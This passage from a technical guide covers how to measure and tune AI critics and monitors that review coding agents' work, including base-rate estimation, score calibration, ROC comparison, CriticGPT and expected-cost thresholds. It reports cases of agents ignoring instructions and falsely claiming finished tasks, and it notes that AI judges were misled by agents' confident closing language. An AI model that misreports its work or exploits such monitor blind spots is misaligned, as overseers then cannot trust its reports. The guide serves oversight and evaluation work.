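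Finally, the error rate depends on what counts as an error and on which model does the work. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran classifiers over about 43,000 randomly chosen sessions of Meta's coding agents and detected misbehaviour in 29%, under a broad definition that included ignoring instructions and repeating failed steps. Sessions with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had fewer ignored instructions than sessions with its Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% against 18.7%) but more endless loops (3.6% against 2.2%). After a model update, an earlier base rate may therefore be too high for one kind of error and too low for another.

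### Checking a random sample

The dependable way to find the base rate is to have people carefully check a random sample of the work that reaches the critic. The sample needs to include work the critic did not flag, because checking only flagged work measures the critic's precision and leaves out the errors it missed. Anthropic, for example, re-graded sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those run with the classifier on. The rate across all sessions is presumably much lower.

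The sample should include only work that reaches the critic. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, only 720 went to the critic. If those 720 included every dangerous action, dangerous actions were about 14 times as common in the critic's workload as among all actions.

The people who check the sample should not see the critic's verdicts, and ideally two of them should check each item. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people separately labeled 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They agreed on 8 of these defective conversations and disagreed on another 8. In seven of the disputed conversations, the defect was real and one person had missed it. A base rate from a single reviewer is therefore likely to be too low.

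Suppose a team checks 400 of the 10,000 changes and finds 8 serious errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, but another sample of the same size could easily have contained 5 or 12. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small counts, gives a 95% range of 1.0% to 3.9%. Over that range, the critic's precision at t = 1 runs from 5% to 18%.

If the team checks 300 changes and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the base rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of drawing 300 sound changes would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The "rule of three" gives the 95% upper limit after n items with no errors as about 3/n. A clean sample of 100 gives a limit of 3%, which doesn't rule out the example's true rate of 2%. A single error in 300 gives a Wilson interval from 0.06% to 1.9%, a thirtyfold range, so the team should calculate its threshold at both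 ends.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment with coding agents in which automatic checkers raised 31 warnings across 168 finished changes. A blind reading found every warning false. By the rule of three, zero errors in 168 changes would put the base rate below 1.8%, but the blind reading covered only the warnings, so that limit holds only if the checkers missed nothing.

The relative width of the interval depends mainly on how many errors turn up. At a base rate of 0.2%, a team would have to check about 4,000 changes to find 8 errors, which at half an hour each would take 2,000 hours. Stratifying the sample, which means sampling more heavily where errors are likely, saves some of this work. In the running example, the team could check 200 flagged and 200 unflagged changes. Suppose it finds 20 errors in the first group and 1 in the second. Flagged changes make up 17.2%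 of the total, so the estimate is

0.172 × 10% + 0.828 × 0.5% = 2.1%

This design is about as precise as a simple random sample of 750 changes. It is weakest in the unflagged group, where each error found represents about 41 in the full 10,000, so finding one more would raise the estimate by 0.4 percentage points.

Pinterest uses a finer version of the same idea every day. Dobi and colleagues give posts a higher chance of selection if they have more views or a higher risk score from a model, but no post's chance is zero. They then weight each selected post by the inverse of its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the samples six- to elevenfold. Relying too heavily on risk makes the estimate less precise, because a few low-risk posts can then dominate it. In a simulation, using the fourth power of the risk score made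 the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

All these intervals need to be wider if errors come in clusters. If an agent misread one instruction and repeated the mistake in eight changes during one session, those eight errors are much weaker evidence than eight independent ones. A common remedy is the clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole sessions at random and recalculates the estimate each time. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits set for them, resamples whole tasks in this way.

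### Correcting the raw flag rate

Hand-checking is slow, whereas the critic's flag rate is available at no extra cost. On its own it is a poor guide: in the running example the critic flags 17.2% of changes when only 2% are flawed. But the critic flags flawed changes at the rate H and sound ones at the rate F, so

flag rate = pH + (1 − p)F

and solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − F) / (H − F)

In the example, this is (0.1723 − 0.1587) / (0.8413 − 0.1587), or 2.0%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula, now called the Rogan-Gladen correction, in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test.

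Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied this correction to AI judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. They estimated the judge's error rates from a small set of answers that people had also marked, and built confidence intervals that account for chance variation in both that set and the answers being scored. They simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 answers to score and 200 human labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy. The correction also reduced the bias for all six models they tested on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two models' answers.

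This method needs only H and F from the labelled data, so a test set in which half the items are flawed is enough. But the critic has to be good. Lee and colleagues compared the correction with estimating accuracy directly from the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, the correction was not more precise with any of the seven judges they examined. On an easier benchmark, it was more precise with a judge using GPT-4.1-mini.

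At low base rates, sampling error in F can make the correction useless. Suppose the team in the running example measured F on 500 sound changes. The margin of error would be 3.2 percentage points either way, so the true F could be anywhere from 12.7% to 19.1%. The lower value gives a base rate of 6.4%, and the higher one gives −2.8%, which is impossible. The errors add only 1.4 points to the flag rate, less than half the margin on F. To estimate the base rate to within half a point, the team would need about 42,000 sound changes with known labels, whereas a hand-checked random sample would need about 3,000 changes. Counting flags at a stricter threshold helps somewhat, because F and its margin are both smaller there.

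*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, calls the corrected count "meaningless" when only about one report in a thousand contains a case. The study therefore applies the correction only within a group of reports where cases are far more common. A team could similarly limit the correction to high-risk changes, but it would still need to check a sample of the rest by hand.

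Some studies replace an impossible negative estimate with zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of points from peer reviews were similar, and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. When it matched fewer than 3.2% of the pairs in a larger set, the corrected rate would have been negative, so the study set it to zero. But with only 94 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 9%. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty, but a zero reported without an interval would look far more certain than it is.

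The correction doesn't help when a critic never flags anything, because with a flag rate of zero the formula gives at most zero, whatever the true error rate. In the food-ordering system that Zhang and colleagues studied, the automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in those conversations. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

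H and F must also apply to the work that the critic is now judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge, Mistral Large, mark two models' answers to biology questions. The difference H − F was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. Because the correction divides by this difference, a one-point error in the flag rate becomes an error of about 2.6 points for the first model and about 11 for the second. Using H and F measured on one model to correct the results for another can even reverse a comparison between them, so a team that replaces its coding model should measure H and F again.

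Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when F reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, F is 92% of the flag rate, which makes the uncorrected rate useless and the corrected rate unreliable, so a hand-checked sample is the better choice. When the correction is more stable, a team can report both rates, as *ScopeBench* does.

### Adjusting probabilities to a new base rate

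Some critics give each change a probability of error. The probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the changes given an 80% probability are in fact flawed. A critic calibrated on a test set in which half the changes are flawed will give probabilities that are far too high in ordinary use.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, show how to correct them without retraining. Let p₀ be the base rate in the calibration data and p the base rate in use. For a critic with two verdicts, their formula amounts to

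new odds = old odds × [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Suppose a critic calibrated on a set in which half the changes are flawed gives a change an 80% probability of error, or odds of 4 to 1. At a base rate of 2%, the odds become 4 to 49, a probability of 7.5%. A team should still flag the change if its break-even probability is 2%, but not if it is 10%. The adjustment doesn't change how the critic ranks the changes, so the ROC curve stays the same.

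When p is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores themselves. They start with p₀, adjust every probability, take the average as the new estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers from two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method's estimate was 14.7%, and adjusting the outputs raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%. They did not test shares below 10%, and an overestimate of nearly five points would more than triple a base rate of 2%. For rare errors, it is safer to take p from a hand-checked sample and use only the formula.

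The formula assumes that the original probabilities were well calibrated and that only the mix of flawed and sound work has changed. Flawed code changes must get the same spread of scores in use as they did in the calibration data, and the same must hold for sound ones. This may not hold if the calibration data contained glaring planted errors and the real ones are subtle, or if a new coding model makes different mistakes. The critic may then give a subtle error too low a probability even when p is correct, and the team needs newly labelled examples from current work to recalibrate it.

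## Measuring the critic and comparing it with others

Recalibration adjusts a critic's score, but many critics don't produce one. For example, a language model reviewing a change to a login function may write that the session might never expire if the server's clock moves backwards, without giving a score. Such a critic has only one operating point. To plot its ROC curve or move its threshold, a team first has to turn its prose into a score.

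### Getting a score from a critic that writes prose

Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. A team can therefore ask the model "Does this change contain a serious error?" and use the probability of the token "yes" as the score. This method takes one call and gives finely graded scores, but it works only if the model's provider releases the probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, that Google's Gemini models stopped returning them at version 3.0, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

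The probability also depends on how the question is worded. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested models on 1,000 small puzzles whose exact probabilities could be calculated. One version of the open model Qwen3.5-4B assigned probabilities to an event and its opposite that added up to 1.8 on average instead of 1. The paper also tested Jev, a commercial decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. In one puzzle where the correct probability was 69%, Jev gave 84% when the question was yes-or-no and 97% when it was a choice between two options. Under a rule of answering only when the probability was at least 90%, the two wordings led to different actions on 32.8% of the puzzles. A threshold chosen with one wording is therefore unsafe to use with another.

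Any model can also state its confidence as a number. Earlier studies found these numbers too high and bunched at round values, and recommended token probabilities instead. Hsiao found this advice out of date for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, at least for judging summaries, where stated confidence worked better on the more subjective questions. Bunching can still make the score useless. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 228 modules of hardware code, half of which had bugs. Google's Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of the 228, although it was wrong about 48. A threshold on that score can separate at most four modules from the rest.

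Another approach is to run the critic several times and use the share of runs that flag the change as its score. Mahmud tried this with three models, running each five times per module, and 93–94% of the modules received five identical verdicts. GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong verdict five times on 28 modules and gave mixed verdicts on only 16. Five runs cost five times as much as one, and the resulting score is nearly always 0 or 1.

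Votes from different models vary more. When Mahmud flagged a module only if both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it, the pair missed 4 bugs and raised 1 false alarm. When he flagged a module if either Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it, they missed no bugs and raised 16 false alarms. But different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 36 of Jev's most confident errors in grading text. Three other models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 104 of 108 verdicts. Independent errors would have produced about 61.

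Stricter or looser instructions, like the guidelines that steer OpenAI's code reviewer, give a few separate operating points. The order of the answer can also change how the critic behaves. Under Mahmud's standard prompt, the model had to give a verdict and then a reason. Under a second prompt, it had to trace the code step by step before giving its verdict. With the second prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's false-alarm rate fell from 53.5% to 18.4%, but its miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. The prompt mainly changed this model's threshold, since its d' hardly moved (1.9 to 2.0) while its criterion rose from −1.0 to −0.1. Gemma 4 got better at telling good code from bad. Its false-alarm rate fell from 38.6% to 15.8% with no extra misses, which raised its d' from 2.1 to 2.8.

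Finally, a team can have the critic rank its findings and report only the top few, up to a fixed cap. Lowering the cap removes the weakest findings from each review. But the cap applies regardless of how strong the evidence is. With a cap of three, a critic may report three trivial complaints about a sound change and leave out a fourth real defect in a bad one.

### Counting comments or whole changes

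Before measuring the critic, the team has to decide whether to count single comments or whole changes. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires a count of the sound items that the critic left alone. Sound changes are easy to count, but nobody can count the false comments that a critic could have made and didn't. Counting comments therefore gives precision and a hit rate, but no false-alarm rate or ROC curve. The nearest substitute is the average number of false comments per change.

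Counting whole changes gives all the rates but can credit the critic for rejecting a buggy change for the wrong reason. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o's explanations for rejecting buggy code matched the symptom 98.2% of the time on one benchmark, but the type of bug only 59.1% of the time. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. A critic that rejects most changes will catch most bugs even if it misidentifies them, and the change's author may then repair the wrong thing.

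Comment counts can also underrate a critic. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tests reviewers on 30 documents with five planted errors each. It counts every finding that doesn't match a planted error as false, even if the finding correctly identifies a defect that was already in the document. Unless a person checks the unmatched findings, a thorough critic will look worse than it is.

The right unit for counting hits and false alarms depends on what a flag does. If it blocks a change or sends the whole change to a reviewer, the natural unit is the change, as in the running example. A flagged change should then count as a hit only if at least one comment identifies the real defect. If authors have to verify each comment, the false comments matter too. Suppose a critic leaves three comments on a flawed change and one of them is right. Counting by change gives one hit, but the author also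 has to check two false comments. If each takes half an hour, the hit rate and false-alarm rate leave out an hour of the author's work.

### CriticGPT and the number of findings

OpenAI faced most of these problems in 2024 with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that critiqued ChatGPT's code. It was meant to help the contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it.

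Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They tested the bugs on an existing critic, aiming for ones it missed in at least one of three attempts. They then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own bug descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they scored whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it covered every severe problem, whether it invented problems or nitpicked, and how helpful it was overall. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to earn high scores from it. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to look for, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

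Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each task. But it invented more problems than they did. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to include something false or petty.

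They turned this pattern into a dial with a method called Force Sampling Beam Search. A highlight is a passage quoted from the code with a comment attached. For each answer, the method samples 28 critiques, forcing the model to produce highlights, and picks the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose one critique has 2 highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and another has 5 highlights and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique scores higher. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. Raising the modifier acts like lowering a threshold, and doesn't require retraining the critic. Unlike a fixed cap, the modifier also lets the number of findings vary with the answer, because a weak extra finding can reduce the reward score by more than the added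 length raises the total. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which corresponded to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique length. The standard version of CriticGPT used the 50th and produced four highlights on average.

Across the four settings, longer critiques were more comprehensive, while shorter ones contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better combination of these two qualities than the model alone reached at any setting. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Without the search step, CriticGPT was conservative and less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, but it did better on both qualities than a version of ChatGPT with similar training.

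Both axes of this curve show how often raters favoured one critique over another, and every answer in the test contained a known bug, so it is not an ROC curve and gives no false-alarm rate on sound code. McAleese and colleagues came closer to measuring false alarms in a separate experiment, in which they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT claimed a problem, a person who read the critique found a substantial one 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers as heavily.

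McAleese and colleagues could adjust the trade-off between misses and false alarms but had no way to choose a setting. "We do not currently know what balance is optimal", they wrote of the effect on the contractors' ratings. To find out, they would have had to collect data and train separately at every setting, which they considered far too expensive. They had measured the trade-off, but not how much harm a miss or a false alarm does.

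### Building a test set

A test set needs flawed items to measure H and sound ones to measure F. Planting errors is the easy way to get flawed items, but planted errors can be much easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by language models, but only 9 of 504 planted ones, which changed a single operator or value. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap for software. The reviewers' F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, was 0.847 on planted bugs, which were short, familiar and unambiguous, and 0.066 on real ones.

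Naturally occurring errors have the opposite weakness, because a team only knows about the ones somebody found. McAleese and colleagues used both kinds and noted that their natural bugs were easier for people to spot than their inserted ones, since a person had already caught each natural bug. Contractors had deliberately made the inserted bugs subtle. A team should use both kinds and report their hit rates separately. If the two rates differ greatly, the real errors are the better guide, particularly those found after release, which earlier reviews had missed.

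The items should also come from the work the critic will judge. Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96% of the bugs in Mahmud's short hardware modules. In Shen and colleagues' test, the same model at its high effort setting caught 49% of the wrong patches that AI agents had written for real software.

Sound items need as much care as flawed ones. Mahmud paired each buggy module with a correct one for the same specification, so a reviewer could not succeed by treating certain kinds of task as risky. Reviewers raised many false alarms because they misapplied language rules, assumed requirements that were not in the specification, or objected to unusual but legal code. Plain, tidy changes would not have revealed these weaknesses. A team can collect suspicious-looking sound items from changes that an earlier critic flagged and people then cleared. It should report results on these items separately, because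 they give a much higher F than ordinary work does.

A few wrong labels can badly distort the results. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and found six in which the module labeled buggy was equivalent to the correct one and failed its test only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses. All 12 reviewers got one of the remaining modules wrong because the specification did not match the reference solution. When every critic gets an item wrong, its label should therefore be checked first.

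*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) shows a way to check labels without having a person label every answer. Two AI judges marked 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. A person who could not see their verdicts then labelled all 252, plus 252 of the answers on which the judges agreed, and the study weighted the two groups by their share of the 3,000. One judge tended to reject answers that the person accepted, and the other tended to accept answers that the person rejected. The sample of agreements is essential because models often share confident mistakes. If people still disagree about an item after discussion, the team can calculate H and F with and without it.

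A reliability coefficient measures how consistently the parts of a test rank the answers. It can miss a judge's mistakes, although some evaluators treat it as a grade for the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers for particular claims. One common coefficient was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for a perfect set of verdicts, so it showed almost nothing about the model's mistakes. Comparing the verdicts with correct labels showed that the model accepted 10.4% of claims that were absent from the answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Because the mistakes clustered by question, Zhu resampled whole questions to get intervals of 5.5% to 15.5% for the first rate and 0.0% to 0.3% for the second.

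### How many items the test needs

Both H and F need confidence intervals, especially when a score is perfect. If a critic raises no false alarms on 300 sound changes, its false-alarm rate could still be about 1% by the rule of three, which would mean about 98 false alarms among the example's 9,800 sound changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 bugs, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its miss rate extends to 3.2%.

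For other rates, the number of items needed is roughly 3.84 × r × (1 − r) / m², where r is the expected rate and m the margin of error at 95% confidence. For the example's critic, this gives:

| Rate to measure | Expected value | Margin wanted | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at t = 1 | 84% | 5 points | about 200 flawed |
| False-alarm rate at t = 1 | 16% | 1 point | about 5,100 sound |
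| False-alarm rate at t = 2 | 2.3% | 0.5 points | about 3,400 sound |

F needs the narrower margin because sound changes are so common. In the example, misestimating H by one percentage point changes the number of caught errors by 2, while misestimating F by the same amount changes the number of false alarms by 98. Suppose a team measures F at t = 2 on only 1,000 sound changes and counts 23 false alarms. The Wilson interval for F runs from 1.5% to 3.4%, so the critic's precision could be anywhere from 23% to 40%, even if H and the base rate are known exactly.

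The team can estimate F without hand-checking thousands of sound changes. It can run the critic on 10,000 ordinary changes and hand-check only those the critic flags. At t = 2 that is about 323 changes, of which 223 turn out to be sound. Dividing 223 by 10,000 gives 2.2%, very close to the true F of 2.3%, because few of the 10,000 changes are flawed. The checkers should also see some unflagged changes, so that they can't assume every change they see was flagged. This method estimates only F, so the team still needs a separate set of known errors to measure H.

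### Comparing critics

Comparing two critics is simple when one has both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate, but more often each is better on only one of these. In Mahmud's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs but rejected 13.2% of the correct modules, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the bugs and rejected 1.8% of the correct modules. If those rates held in the running example, Flash would catch 7 more errors than Haiku and raise about 1,120 more false alarms, or about 160 for each extra error caught. A team willing to accept at most 50 false alarms per extra error caught should choose Haiku.

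This choice may depend more on thresholds than on ability. The formula for d' gives no finite value at a hit rate of 100%, so a common correction adds half an item to each count. With that correction, d' is about 3.7 for Flash and 3.8 for Haiku, and the criterion is about −0.8 for Flash and 0.1 for Haiku. If the standard model holds, the two are about equally good at telling buggy modules from correct ones, and Flash with a stricter threshold would perform much like Haiku.

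Both critics reviewed the same modules, so only the modules on which they disagreed help to decide between them. Mahmud uses McNemar's test to check whether these disagreements favour one critic more than would be expected by chance. All four disagreements about buggy modules favoured Flash, but chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. The difference in false alarms, 15 against 2, is far too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

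When critics produce scores, a team can compare whole ROC curves. The area under the curve is convenient but covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, most of which no team would tolerate. Suppose Critic A is the example's critic, and Critic B is the variant described earlier, whose flawed curve is 1.5 times as wide. A has an area of 0.92 and B only 0.87, yet their curves cross:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms (of 9,800) | Errors A catches (of 200) | Errors B catches (of 200) |
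|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 | 32 | 50 |
| 2.3% | 223 | 100 | 100 |
| 16% | 1,555 | 168 | 150 |
| 50% | 4,900 | 195 | 182 |

B is the better critic for a team that can tolerate fewer than 223 false alarms, and A is better for everyone else. The total area barely reflects B's advantage because false-alarm rates below 2.3% make up only 2.3% of its width. Such a team can instead compare the average hit rates within that usable range, which are 36% for A and 41% for B.

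The practical limit is often how many flags people can read. In that case, it is natural to compare critics' hit rates when each flags the same share of the work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared monitors this way on false successes, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one. Advani found 616 false successes among 9,876 runs of simulated customer service.

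One monitor was a small classifier trained on word patterns in the transcripts. The others were five general AI models, with several prompts each, that judged whether the agent had completed the task. The best of them was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's closing message. The area under the curve was 0.83 for the classifier on tasks it had not seen in training, and 0.64 for the best judge. The hit rates show what this meant for reviewers:

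| Share of runs flagged | Classifier's hit rate | Classifier's precision | Best AI judge's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% |

With 10% of runs flagged, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%, but half of the classifier's flags were wrong. The comparison also favors the classifier, because the published rates imply that about 7% of its test runs were false successes, against about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect monitor that flags 10% of runs can find only about a fifth of the false successes. At the classifier's mix of runs, the judge would have found roughly 15% of them, and only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. That is still not much better than flagging runs at random, which would have found 10%.

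Advani attributes this to the agents' confident closing language, which the judges treated as evidence of success. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The classifier learned the vocabulary of particular tasks, which made it less accurate on others. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the area fell to about 0.67. A simpler classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain. A small trained classifier is worth including in any comparison if the team has labelled examples of its own work.

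### Calibration of AI judges

A critic only has to rank changes well for an ROC curve, but its probabilities must be calibrated if they are to be compared with a break-even probability. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting verdicts into bands by confidence, comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts, and averaging the gaps. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured it for eight decision models that chose the better of two answers. On a set of everyday user questions, the error ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The worst model, Solar Decide, had an average confidence of 90% but was right 67% of the time.

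Calibration on one kind of task may not hold on another. The model Clef had a calibration error of 0.18 on the everyday questions but 0.02 on questions with definite answers, while Kev's error rose from 0.10 to 0.20. Even well-calibrated models were swayed by irrelevant cues. When Lukassen and colleagues tested models with the better answer rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. For most other cues, low confidence was a useful warning that a verdict might flip. Verdicts given with less than 60% confidence flipped 30% of the time, compared with 3% for those given with more than 90%.

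Prompts can make models' stated confidence more accurate. Hsiao tested this on ten models that checked whether texts were faithful to their sources. The prompt told them that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue for both answers before deciding. Calibration error fell for all ten models, for example from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. Most of the improvement came from the warning about overconfidence. The combined prompt slightly raised the newer models' balanced accuracy but lowered the older models' by an average of 1.8 points. Asking for reasons before the verdict may also improve calibration. In Mahmud's test, it reduced GPT-4.1's Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the truth, from 0.27 to 0.13.

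With enough labelled data, a team can also correct the scores afterwards. A single correction for all items leaves the scores wrong for some groups if, for example, the critic is overconfident about long changes and underconfident about short ones. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) searches for such groups automatically and corrects each one. On five sets of human preferences between two answers, this raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average and cut log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, by about 24%. It worked best on the largest sets, with tens of thousands of comparisons, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. A team with only 200 known errors can probably make little more than a single overall correction.

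A low average calibration error does not show that a critic is useful. A critic that gave every change in the running example a 2% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the team tell flawed changes from sound ones. The average can also hide poor calibration near the break-even probability, where it matters most. If that probability is 5%, the team needs to know whether about 5% of the changes scored near it are flawed. If the team checks 400 such changes and finds 20 flawed, the true rate could still be anywhere from 3.3% to 7.6%. A test set in which half the items are flawed may contain hardly any scores near 5%.

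A team does not need calibrated probabilities if it sets a cutoff directly on labelled data. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a cutoff and otherwise passes the item to a person. The method chooses the cutoff on a held-out labelled sample so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays below a chosen limit, as long as future items resemble the sample. When the errors a critic looks for are rare, the team should limit the miss rate or the false-alarm rate instead, because a critic that never flags anything already has a low overall error rate.

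## Calculating the threshold

Once a team has estimated the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the base rate, and the critic's hit and false-alarm rates, it can calculate which threshold has the lowest average cost. To do this, the team compares the cost of the misses that a slightly lower threshold would prevent with the cost of the false alarms it would add.

### The expected-cost rule

M and A measure each mistake against the correct verdict, so a correct verdict counts as costing nothing. A change is flawed with probability p, and the critic then misses it with probability 1 − H. It is sound with probability 1 − p, and the critic then flags it with probability F. The expected cost per change is therefore

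p(1 − H)M + (1 − p)FA

Suppose the team lowers the threshold a little. The hit rate rises by ΔH, which saves pM × ΔH per change, and the false-alarm rate rises by ΔF, which adds (1 − p)A × ΔF. The expected cost is lowest where the saving and the addition are equal:

ΔH / ΔF = ((1 − p) / p) × (A / M)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which falls as the threshold falls. The team should lower the threshold until the slope drops to the value of the right side, R. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving this rule for signal detection in 1954.

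The slope at any score also equals the height of the flawed curve divided by the height of the sound curve at that score. This is the score's likelihood ratio, so the critic should flag a change when it exceeds R. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by p / (1 − p), the odds before the critic looked, gives the odds that this particular change is flawed. The critic should therefore flag the change when those odds exceed A / M, or equivalently when the probability that it is flawed exceeds the break-even probability, A / (A + M).

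If a critic outputs well-calibrated probabilities, the team needs only the cutoff A / (A + M). Those probabilities already include the base rate, so also adjusting the cutoff for rare errors would count their rarity twice. If the critic outputs a raw score, the team needs the likelihood ratio. If it has only a few settings, the team can use the slopes between them.

It is safer to get a probability from the critic and compare it with the threshold in ordinary code than to write the costs into the critic's prompt. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gave language models the cost of each mistake and found that, without special training, they failed to apply the threshold properly.

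### The threshold for the running example

In the standard model, the likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to R and solving for x gives the best threshold:

t = d'/2 + ln(R) / d'

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second term raises the threshold when R is above 1 and lowers it when R is below 1.

The team in the running example would accept 50 false alarms to avoid one miss, so M / A is 50. At a base rate of 2%, R is 49 / 50, or 0.98, and t is 1 + ln(0.98) / 2, or 0.99. The rarity of errors and the harm of a miss almost cancel out, which leaves the threshold near the midpoint. The table gives the total of false alarms and misses for 10,000 changes, counting each miss as 50 false alarms.

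| Threshold | Errors missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4,900 | 5,128 |
| 0.99 | 31 | 1,579 | 3,141 |
| 2 | 100 | 223 | 5,223 |
| 3 | 168 | 13 | 8,427 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Flag nothing | 200 | 0 | 10,000 |

(The costs come from unrounded counts.)

The change to the login function that scored 1.4 has a likelihood ratio of e^0.8, or about 2.2. Its probability of error is 4.3%, above the break-even probability of 2.0%, so the critic should flag it even though it is probably sound.

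Small errors in the threshold raise the total cost only slightly. The total is about 3% above the minimum at thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2, but 18–19% above it at 0.5 and 1.5. Calculating the threshold to two decimal places is pointless when the base rate is known only to within a factor of two.

The standard model's assumption of equal widths matters somewhat more when the best threshold is far from the midpoint. If the flawed curve in the example were 1.5 times as wide, the best threshold would rise from 0.99 to 1.07. At a base rate of 0.2%, the same change would raise it from 2.15 to 2.34. *Finding the Optimal Threshold of a Parametric ROC Curve* (Hwang, Hung and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for both equal and unequal widths.

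### Accepting more misses when errors are rare

At a base rate of 0.2%, R rises to 499 / 50, or about 10, and the best threshold rises to 2.15. The hit rate falls from 84% to 44%, so the critic catches about 9 of the 20 errors and raises about 157 false alarms.

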